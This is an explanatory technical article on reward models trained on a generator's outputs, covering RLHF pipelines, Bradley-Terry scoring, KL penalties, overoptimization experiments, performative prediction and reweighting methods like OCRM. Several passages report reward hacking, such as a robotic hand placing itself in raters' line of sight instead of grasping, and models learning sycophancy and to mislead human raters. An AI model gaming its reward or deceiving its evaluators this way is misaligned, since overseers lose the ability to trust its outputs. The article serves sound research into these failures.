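# Learned quality scorers trained on a model's own outputs and then used as its reward

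## How a learned quality scorer becomes a reward

Developers of models that generate text, images, video or speech usually want more than a faithful imitation of the training data. They want summaries that leave out nothing important, or pictures that match their captions. Nobody can write down a formula for most of these qualities, but developers can collect some of the model's outputs, have someone judge them, and fit a second model to predict the judgements. This second model, the quality scorer, takes an output and returns a number meant to track how good the output is. The developers then train the first model, the generator, to produce outputs with higher scores.

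Researchers call the scorer a reward model when they use it for training and a judge when they use it for evaluation. They often call the generator a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The best-known version of the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned raw language models into chat assistants. The procedure is awkward because the scorer learns from outputs that the generator produced before this training. The training changes the outputs, so the scorer ends up scoring outputs unlike those it learned from.

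### One prompt through the pipeline

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, uses the example prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". The generator writes two answers. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while answer B attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A person reads both and picks A. The developers store the prompt, both answers and the choice, and repeat this for many thousands of prompts. They then train a scorer on this collection so that it tends to give the higher number to the answer a person picked. After that, the generator answers new prompts, the scorer marks each answer, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, without anyone needing to read them.

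The label source is whatever supplies the verdicts that the scorer learns from. Here it is a person, but it can also be a formula, a larger model or the generator itself.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, carried out these steps at OpenAI on summaries of Reddit posts. They collected summaries from the current generator, its starting version, the posts' writers and several baseline models. Paid labellers chose the better summary in each pair, and the published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. The scorer was a language model that could already summarize, with an added layer that outputs a single number. When a generator with 1.3 billion parameters was trained with the scorer as its reward, labellers preferred its summaries over the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only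 imitated human summaries. Some of the gain from this kind of training came from longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

### From choices to scores

People disagree about which of two answers is better. Even the researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A scorer therefore has to predict how probable a choice is, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a score s and sets

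P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%.

Fitting minimizes a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the person's actual choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Each choice of A widens the gap between the scores with a gradient of 0.27, and each choice of B narrows it with a gradient of 0.73 (in each case, one minus the probability of the choice made). If 73 people in a hundred pick A, these effects cancel and the gap stays at one point. The size of the gap therefore reflects how lopsided the choices were.

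The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scoring the answers 102 and 101 instead of 2 and 1 leaves every probability unchanged. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore cannot settle whether a sky answer with a score of 2 is better than a cake recipe with a score of 1.5. A single network scores both, which puts them in some order, but none of the labels compare them. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, but this single shift for the whole dataset leaves the constants for individual prompts undetermined. In scorers that learn from ratings, say on a scale of 1 to 10, these constants are not arbitrary.

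The Bradley-Terry model is also based on the assumption that one number can represent a response's quality. *Lecture 8* of the same course lists reasons to doubt this, including that people's preferences drift during labelling and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert treats Bradley-Terry as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

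### Three ways to use a score

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The generator produces n answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the developers keep the top one. This changes the answers users see without changing the generator. Researchers express the size of this change as a KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 0.64 for n = 4 and only about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

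Developers can also fine-tune the generator on the winning answers, a method called rejection sampling. The free constant does not affect which answer scores best for each prompt, but it can distort the selection when developers keep the highest scores from a pool of all prompts, because the fitting does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Lambert also warns that pooling can favour easy prompts.

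Reinforcement learning changes the generator directly. The algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the summarization team used, trains an additional network to supply the expectation and limits how far a single update can move the generator. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the additional network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 average 1, so the answers count as +2, 0, −1 and −1, and adding 100 to all four scores would leave those values unchanged. *CANDOR* (2026), a paper on image generators, concludes that a reward matters in GRPO only through how it compares samples of the same prompt. However, the implementation it describes then divides these differences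 by the spread of scores across the whole batch, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can still shrink the updates, though it cannot change which answers gain probability.

PPO and GRPO use only the score itself. But because the scorer is a neural network, it can also supply a gradient for an image, which shows how each pixel would have to change for the score to rise. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise from a random start over a few dozen steps, and each step is a smooth function of the one before. Developers can therefore pass the gradient back through the scorer and the denoising steps into the generator's weights. The loss is the score with its sign reversed, as *ImageReFL* (2025) describes. This does not work directly for text generators, because each word is a discrete choice.

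In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used a learned scorer's gradient to raise its score more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method had. The scorer was the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10. They used it ready-made instead of fitting it to their own generator's outputs. The speed figure measures only the score. The pictures improved at first but then collapsed into near-identical images.

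They also found that gradients can explode when passed back through the full chain of steps, and that using only the last few steps, or just one, worked better. Which steps should carry the gradient is still an open question for the newer flow-matching image generators, and *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) compares several answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), direct gradients are the most common form of reward-based fine-tuning for diffusion models, and developers have extended them to video.

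### The KL penalty

A generator under pressure to raise its score can drift into outputs that resemble nothing in the scorer's training data. The usual restraint is a penalty on distance from the starting point. Training then maximizes the average, over prompts x and the generator's own answers y, of

s(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the generator now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave before training began. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original, and β sets its price. If the generator has become eight times as likely to write some answer, the logarithm is 2.1, and with β = 0.05 the penalty takes about 0.1 off the score.

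Stiennon and colleagues included the term to discourage the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the scorer saw during training.

The strength of the penalty depends on β. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives that the best possible generator under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(s/β), where s is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (The rescaling also removes any constant added to all the scores for a prompt.) An extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability, relative to its rivals, by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. This factor is the same whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake by the scorer, so the penalty limits how much the generator changes but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

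By 2026 many recipes for training reasoning models and agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, had dropped the term, according to Lambert. Much of that training takes its reward from a program that verifies the answer. Lambert attributes the change to such rewards being much less prone to exploitation than reward models, so it is only limited evidence that training with a learned scorer can drop the term too.

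### The gold-scorer experiment

To find out when a rising score stops meaning better quality, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly during training, which is expensive with human raters. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the human raters, and much of the later evidence relies on their design.

The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from earlier OpenAI work and treated its scores as the ground truth, calling it the gold scorer. They used it to label pairs of the generator's answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, until they had 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth of these for testing and trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they trained the generator against a small scorer, which they kept frozen, and scored the resulting outputs with both scorers, using the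 gold score as the measure of success. In these runs the gold score rose at first and later fell while the small scorer's score kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimization.

The design also makes remedies easy to test. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, they found that it acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

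Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, justify using a large "gold" scorer in place of people by analogy: a small scorer imitating a large one resembles a large scorer imitating something bigger still, the human mind. The analogy covers only part of the problem. The experiment measures fitting error well, which is the gap between a scorer's score and the one the label source would have given. But a scorer can also go wrong through labelling error, the gap between the label source's judgement and the quality the developers wanted, and in a gold-scorer experiment this is zero by definition. If confident but wrong answers had fooled the people who labelled the gold scorer's own training data, the gold scorer would reward such answers and the experiment would not count them as failures. Gao and colleagues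 name this as the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, in which case the results might not carry over to human labellers.

A generator can earn a high gold score even when its outputs are repetitive. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold scorer with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the verdicts. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller scorers on the gold scorer's verdicts, again using human-written stories, so none of the scorers had learned from the generator's outputs. Training the generator on the smaller scorers' preferences raised its gold rating substantially, but in one configuration, 94% of its stories opened with the same line when that rating peaked. The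 study's main finding was that scorers that give only a verdict usually train better generators than scorers that reason first. However, when a different large model judged a sample of the stories, those from generators trained with verdict-only scorers won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which Raychev and colleagues call inconclusive.

Two methods partly avoid the problem. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, fitted one scorer to each half, trained the generator against one scorer and evaluated the results with the other. This exposes errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors that both halves share. The summarization team used a more expensive method, having labellers compare outputs at several strengths of optimization. Light training against an early version of the team's scorer improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse.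 The evidence that overoptimization exists therefore does not depend on gold scorers, although most of the detailed curves do.

### Whose outputs the scorer learns from

Developers often collect the outputs for labelling from the model they are about to train, because the scorer will have to mark that model's outputs. A scorer has limited capacity and a limited number of labels, and it tends to be most accurate on the kind of material that fills its training set. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the right scorer at each moment of training is the one that best matches human preferences on the generator's current outputs. A scorer fitted to the starting model's outputs is guaranteed to meet that standard only at the first step, even with unlimited labels. This is also a reason to collect new labels as the generator changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) note in *Reward Model Overoptimisation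 in Iterated RLHF* that fresh pairs bring the generator's current outputs within the range of the next scorer's training data.

Many widely used scorers were not trained specifically on the outputs of the model they reward. PickScore and Human Preference Score v2, two popular image scorers, learned from people's choices between pictures made by diffusion models. A developer who downloads one of them may well apply it to a generator that made none of those pictures.

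## What is circular in the arrangement, and what is not

When a scorer learns from a generator's outputs and then trains the same generator, three different dependences can be called circular. Only one of them creates a closed loop that nothing new enters.

Input dependence means the outputs in the scorer's training set came from the generator. Label dependence means the labels on those outputs also came from the generator, or from the scorer itself. Grading dependence means developers train the generator with a scorer and then use the same scorer to measure the improvement.

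A scorer trained on a generator's own outputs (input dependence) can still learn something those outputs do not contain, namely which of them people preferred. The training becomes circular only if the generator also supplies the verdicts (label dependence). An error in the verdicts then passes into the scorer, then into the generator, and returns in the next round's verdicts, with no outside judgments to correct it.

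Grading dependence is a fault of measurement that hides errors from the developers, but the generator may still have improved. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from search engines. Reordering results with an automatic judge improved them according to human assessors, but those assessors gave only 0.68 to 0.72 to twelve systems that the judge scored above 0.95. The judge was a prompted language model, not a scorer fitted to those systems' outputs. The overlap can also be accidental. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on evaluating machine-written reports, warns that a shared underlying model or a similar prompt is enough to cause it.

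Which dependences arise varies with the label source:

| Label source | Do the inputs come from the generator? | Do the labels? | Can developers grade with something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Often, though many scorers learn from other models' outputs | No, although outputs can mislead people | Yes, with new raters, who may share the old raters' blind spots |
| A formula | Often | No | Yes, with people or another formula |
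| Reference examples | In part; the rest are the references | No, the label records where an output came from | Yes, with people |
| A separate model | Often | No, but a related model may share the generator's errors | Yes, with people or an unrelated model |
| The model itself | Yes | Yes | Only by bringing in an outside source |

When a scorer is trained on reference examples, nobody judges the outputs. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), the scorer learns to tell human demonstrations from the current generator's answers to the same prompts. The labels are always correct about an output's origin, but they are a weaker guide to quality, because an answer as good as the demonstration is still labeled as worse.

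### Fitting error and labelling error

Write q for an output's true quality, v for the label source's verdict and s for the score, all on a common scale. The scorer's total error is then the sum of labelling error and fitting error, in that order:

q − s = (q − v) + (v − s)

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the total the proxy gap. More labels, a larger scorer or fresher outputs can shrink the fitting error, but none changes q − v.

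*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) isolates labelling error mathematically by assuming unlimited comparisons and a scorer of unlimited capacity. Even then, if raters favour answers that agree with the user's stance, so does the learned reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a physical example. People judged from flat images whether a robotic hand was grasping an object, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it. A scorer that predicted their verdicts perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour.

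Labelling error can be reduced by changing the verdicts or by changing how the scorer interprets them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tried the first, replacing an imperfect training reward with an exact check of whether answers were correct and programs passed their unit tests. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted grew much less than under the imperfect reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the human verdicts but models the raters' biases, and reports better reward learning even when those biases are detected imperfectly. It also raises the question of what justifies calling a preference "true" when it is not the one the person expressed.

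### A worked example

Let x be the amount of detail in an answer, and let its true quality be q(x) = 4x − x². Quality peaks at 4 when x = 2 and falls back to 0 at x = 4. The scorer can fit only straight lines, which represents the limited capacity of real scorers.

The generator starts at x = 0, and people label outputs close to that point. The curve's slope there is 4, so the scorer learns s = 4x, which is nearly exact for those outputs. If the developers freeze this scorer and train the generator to x = 4, the score is 16 and true quality is 0. Every label was correct, so the entire difference is fitting error.

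Suppose instead that the developers refit the scorer on true labels as the generator moves. Each refit scorer learns the true curve's slope near the generator's current position x, which is 4 − 2x. If the generator moves by a quarter of that slope between refits, it goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so moving in either direction no longer raises the score.

If the labellers overvalue detail and add 2x to every verdict, they report 6x − x² instead of the true quality, 4x − x². Refitting then settles at x = 3, where the slope of the reported score, 6 − 2x, is zero. True quality there is 3, below its maximum of 4 at x = 2.

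Finally, let the scorer label its own data. All its verdicts lie on the line 4x, the best line through them is 4x, and every refit returns it unchanged. The generator moves exactly as it would against a frozen scorer. The table gives x after each round of training, with true quality in brackets:

| Round | True labels | Labels with a bias of 2x | Scorer's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
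| 1 | 1 (3) | 1.5 (3.75) | 1 (3) |
| 2 | 1.5 (3.75) | 2.25 (3.94) | 2 (4) |
| 3 | 1.75 (3.94) | 2.63 (3.61) | 3 (3) |
| 4 | 1.88 (3.98) | 2.81 (3.34) | 4 (0) |
| In the long run | 2 (4) | 3 (3) | no resting point |

With biased labels, quality nearly reaches its maximum in round 2 and then declines, even though the developers refit the scorer every round. The labellers' ratings keep rising throughout, towards 9. Refitting removes the scorer's errors in predicting the ratings but not the errors in the ratings themselves, so quality can fall even while the scorer's outputs match the labellers' ratings.

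Real pipelines often mix outside verdicts with the model's own. If each verdict is 10% truth and 90% the old scorer's prediction, the generator in the example still ends at x = 2, after overshooting to x = 4.87, where quality is −4.2. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general result. When a model predicts a quantity that is partly an outside signal and partly the model's own earlier predictions, repeated retraining converges on the direction of the outside signal, however weak, provided that regularization or rescaling keeps this feedback under control. For example, if item quality accounts for 10% of clicks on a platform and the platform's own ranking for 90%, retraining still ends up ordering items by quality. The gap shrinks by a tenth each round, so closing 90% of it takes about 22 rounds. With no outside signal, retraining never changes the model. An outside signal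 can still be wrong, since any consistent bias among labellers is part of what retraining converges on.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reach a similar conclusion for a loop without a reward. A model generates data, a fixed verifier discards the implausible items, and the model retrains on the rest. In linear regression, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. They also tested the loop on a generator of handwritten digits that started from 500 real images. The verifier had been trained to tell real images from synthetic ones, using each image's origin as its label. The independent measure was the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower. It reached 21.17 after 40 rounds, against 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.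 The strongest verifier had also been trained on 60,000 real images, so it brought a great deal of outside information into the loop. With verifiers trained on less real data, the digits stopped improving early or got worse.

### The charge of circularity, premise by premise

Many scorers learned from other models' outputs. Training a scorer only on its own generator's outputs does less harm than it seems to. Hardt shows that changing how often each kind of input appears does not alter the best predictor, as long as the predictor can represent any function and every relevant input still appears sometimes. A scorer able to fit curves, with labels across the whole range of x, would have learned 4x − x² once and needed no refits. The harm occurs when the scorer's capacity is limited or relevant outputs are missing from the data.

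A scorer trained on a model's own outputs can have information that the model lacks if the labels come from another source. A model that writes both good and bad summaries has no record of which ones readers prefer, and human comparisons supplied that information in OpenAI's summarization project. Even when the model labels its own outputs, the scorer may add information, because a model may be better at judging answers than at writing them.

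Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a language model's verdict on another model's claim adds no justification, because it brings in no new observation, and that a more capable judge would not help. It is a position paper without experiments, and its theorem assumes a system that treats every tool's output as an observation, whether the tool is a sensor or another language model. The argument is sound under that assumption, but it concerns what justifies believing a claim, and training doesn't require that much. A scorer that picks the better of two answers 75% of the time will, on average, push the generator in a useful direction on similar answers, whether or not any single verdict counts as evidence. The argument applies more strongly to developers who cite a model's approval as proof that a result is good.

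*Refitting the scorer to outputs that exploit it can make its errors permanent, depending on the kind of error.* Wang and colleagues describe evaluator and generator adapting to each other and often ending up with the same blind spots. When the scorer overrates a feature because of a poor fit, training fills the next batch of outputs with that feature, and outside labellers then mark it down. This is how flatter lines replaced the line 4x in the example. If the labellers also overrate the feature, their new verdicts confirm the inflated score.

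The rising score comes from the scorer used in training, so it can't show on its own that the model has improved. That is a reason to measure progress another way. Human approval is the obvious alternative, but Casper and colleagues caution that if it supplies both the training signal and the final test, failures in the two will tend to coincide.

The conclusion that such training cannot improve quality does not follow, as the labellers' direct comparisons in the summarization project showed.

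### Stable points and optimal points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of performative predictions, which change the data a model will later learn from. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default, charges more interest, and so raises the risk. A reward model's scores are also performative, because they change the outputs it will score next.

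Let θ stand for the scorer's parameters, and D(θ) for the labelled outputs that exist once the generator has trained against that scorer. The theory defines two kinds of solution:

- θ is a stable point if no other scorer predicts the labels in D(θ) better. Refitting then returns the same scorer.
- θ is an optimal point if its loss on D(θ) is at least as low as the loss of any other scorer θ′ on D(θ′), the data that θ′ itself would bring about.

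Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε bounds how far the data shift per unit of change in the parameters, and β bounds how quickly the loss's gradient changes as the data change. γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, which must be strongly convex (bowl-shaped everywhere). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge.

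The quadratic example can fail in the same way. If the generator moves by the full slope between refits instead of a quarter of it, it jumps from 0 to 4, where the refitted slope is −4, then back to 0, and so on forever. Each line is accurate where the developers fitted it, but the generator moves too far before the next fit. In general, if the generator moves by η times the slope, each round multiplies its offset from x = 2 by 1 − 2η, so it converges only for η between 0 and 1.

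The theorem is only a guide here, because neural scorers do not have strongly convex losses. The basic theory also assumes that the same scorer always produces the same data, which is false if the generator continues from where the last round left it. Later results relax the condition for convergence but prove a weaker kind of stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learner is stable if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, but this stability applies to a random mixture of the successive models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves directly that such a stable mixture exists however the data respond.

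A stable point need not be optimal, because a predictor can lower its loss by making the data easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 + θ for heads produces a true chance of 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 75%. The average squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the forecast is 83% and the true chance is 77%. Although this forecast is wrong about the coin's bias, its error is lower because it makes the coin more biased, and so easier to predict.

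The gap can be much larger. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case where the only stable point is the worst point. The loss is −θz + θ²/2, and the data respond as z = 0.75θ. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to 0. But a model's loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at exactly 0. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports a related result that a forecast that influences what it predicts can match the resulting probabilities perfectly and still receive an arbitrarily bad score.

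Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. The scorer that settled at x = 3 in the quadratic example fits this description. It predicts a verdict of 9, the biased labellers give 9, and more labelling would not reveal that quality is 3.

Even an optimal point in this theory would not be what developers want, because both definitions measure how well the scorer predicts its labels, not how good the outputs are. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, pairs with an obvious winner are the easiest to predict, so a scorer could lower its loss by leading the generator to produce a mixture of good and terrible answers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. *PARL* (2023) criticizes standard RLHF for fitting the scorer as though its data did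 not depend on the generator that the scorer had shaped, and builds that dependence into the scorer's objective. This corrects a real omission, but an objective that rewards only accurate prediction would then also reward steering.

### Auto-induced distribution shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the general phenomenon in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift is not always bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts. Reward training also depends on such a shift, since its purpose is to change what the generator produces.

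Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner exploits such a shift to improve its own results. In their simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next step, so a wrong answer now reduces the loss later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept predicting zero. They often gave the wrong answer once the researchers added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own influence, solved the problem in this test but not in a simulated news recommender.

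Fitting a scorer to a fixed batch of labels resembles the plain version of the test, because the fit does not account for how the scorer will change later batches. Developers unintentionally add an outer loop that does depend on those changes when they train several scorer-generator pairs and keep the pair whose scorer best predicts fresh labels.

Casper and colleagues describe another effect that needs no incentive and can occur even when every label is correct. Labellers can catch the scorer overrating a feature, because that feature becomes more common in the outputs. But features it underrates disappear, and feedback can hardly correct the error once the generator stops producing varied alternatives. If the quality curve in the example had a second, higher peak at x = 8, refitting with perfect labels would still stop at x = 2, because labellers would never see an answer from the other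 peak.

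## Why a scorer loses accuracy as the generator changes

In the quadratic example, the scorer s = 4x had learned from correct labels, yet its scores were useless by the time the generator reached x = 4. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs to a predictor change while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. For a preference scorer, the inputs are pairs of answers. The generator now writes different pairs, but people would judge any given pair as they did before.

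Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimization to fitting the scorer on pairs from the starting generator rather than the current one. Let L₁(θ) be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a scorer with parameters θ on pairs from the current generator, and let θ* be the parameters that minimize it. A scorer fitted to the starting generator's pairs instead converges to θ°, the best parameters for those pairs. L₁(θ°) ≥ L₁(θ*) because θ* minimizes L₁, and labeling more of the starting generator's pairs cannot close any gap between the two losses. Training computes each generator update from the scorer's scores, so the scorer's error carries over to the generator.

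### When the shift does lasting harm

Suppose that answers are either short or long, and that some include an example. People choose an answer with an example over one without 80% of the time when both are short, but only 20% of the time when both are long. Length has no other effect on their choices. The scorer's only input is whether an answer has an example, so it learns a single number, k, the score for including one.

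The starting generator makes 90% of its answers short. Developers collect 10,000 pairs from it, each with one answer that includes an example and one that doesn't. The answer with the example is short in 9,000 pairs, where people choose it 80% of the time, and long in 1,000, where they choose it 20% of the time. People therefore choose it in 7,400 pairs, and the best fit for k, the score the scorer adds for an example, is log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A later generator makes 90% of its answers long. People would choose the answer with the example in only 26% of its pairs, so the best k would be −1.05, but the old scorer still adds 1.05 for an example.

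The scorer lost accuracy only because the mix of answers changed and the scorer was too simple to represent the true preference. If the mix had stayed the same, k = 1.05 would have remained the best available value. The scorer would still have misjudged long answers, but it would rarely have had to score them. If the scorer also took length as an input, it would learn a value of +1.39 for examples in short answers and −1.39 for examples in long ones, whichever generator's pairs it was trained on.

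Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of the second point in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. If the model class contains the true relationship between inputs and labels, then under regularity conditions, maximum likelihood fitting on the old data is optimal for the new inputs, up to a constant factor.

Even such a scorer loses accuracy when data are limited. In the example, only 1,000 pairs provide information about examples in long answers, compared with 9,000 for short ones. The estimate for long answers therefore has about three times the error, and the later generator writes mostly long answers. For linear regression with d features and n labels, Ge and colleagues show that moving the centre of the inputs by a distance a, without changing their spread, raises the error from the order of d/n to the order of (a² + d)/n.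 With ten features and a shift of ten units, the error increases elevenfold. This error shrinks as labels accumulate. Both conditions are needed only for the error that remains with unlimited labels.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to come close to representing the true relationship between inputs and labels. Preference scorers may be an exception, however large the network, because people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single set of scores can represent that ordering.

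### Reweighting the old labels

Developers could collect new labels from the later generator, but labels are expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones, counting a pair more heavily if the current generator is more likely to write it. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), multiplies the loss on each pair of answers a and b to prompt x by

w = π(a|x) · π(b|x) / ( π₀(a|x) · π₀(b|x) )

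where π is the current generator and π₀ the original. The probability of the prompt and the probability of the human choice are the same under both generators, so they cancel. On average, the weighted loss over old pairs equals the plain loss over new ones. Statisticians have long used this technique, called importance weighting. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces its use for covariate shift to Shimodaira (2000), and notes that the correction is unnecessary when the model class contains the truth.

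In the example, a short answer has gone from 90% to 10%, a ratio of 1/9, and a long one has a ratio of 9. The weight of a pair is the product of its two ratios:

| Lengths in the pair | Labelled pairs | Weight | Weighted total | Example preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 8,100 | 1/81 | 100 | 80% |
| One of each | 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 | 50% |
| Both long | 100 | 81 | 8,100 | 20% |

The weighted totals match the mix that the later generator would produce, and refitting gives a k of −1.05 without any new labels. The estimate is noisier, however, because a hundred pairs now carry 81% of the weight. It is about as reliable as one from 152 equally weighted pairs.

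Weights grow much faster in real text, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the current generator makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 14,000 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 190 million. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate estimation takes roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. In the worst case, fewer samples are not enough, and this many are enough if the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average. Since a pair has twice the divergence of a single answer, the 278,496 pairs in the OCRM experiments would be enough for exact weights up to a divergence of about 6 per answer. At a divergence of 20, well within the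 range of the OCRM paper's plots, exact weights would require roughly e⁴⁰ pairs, or more than 10¹⁷.

The usual compromise is to flatten the weights by raising each to a power η between 0 and 1. In the example, η = 1/2 turns the weights into 1/9, 1 and 9. The refitted k is then 0, halfway between the old value and the correct one, but the estimate is as steady as one from about 1,300 pairs. Dividing by a mixture of the two generators' probabilities is another option, and it caps the weights.

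Ackermann and colleagues also prove an error bound for the unflattened weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the reweighted scorer on the current generator's pairs exceeds the lowest loss possible for its class by no more than

4 · W · R + W · C · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / N )

N is the number of pairs, W the largest possible weight and C the largest possible loss. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of scorers can fit random noise. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N and grow in proportion to W, so a largest weight of 81 requires 6,561 times as many pairs as a largest weight of 1 to give the same guarantee. The bound does not show how good the best scorer in the class is, and according to the paper, a corrected scorer need not lead the generator to an optimum.

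### Tests on summaries and chatbot answers

The main OCRM experiments used Reddit summaries and a shortened version of AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions. In both, the scorer learned from the starting generator's outputs. A gold scorer with 8 billion parameters labelled pairs of these outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The same gold scorer compared the trained generator's answers with reference answers, so the evaluation was independent of the scorer used in training but not of the source of its labels. No people judged the results.

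The generators came from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. Training ran in stages of 100,000 samples. Before each new stage, the researchers refitted the scorer with new weights and moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current generator. The table gives win rates against the reference answers, in percent:

| Method | Summaries: Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaFarm: Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B |
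|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

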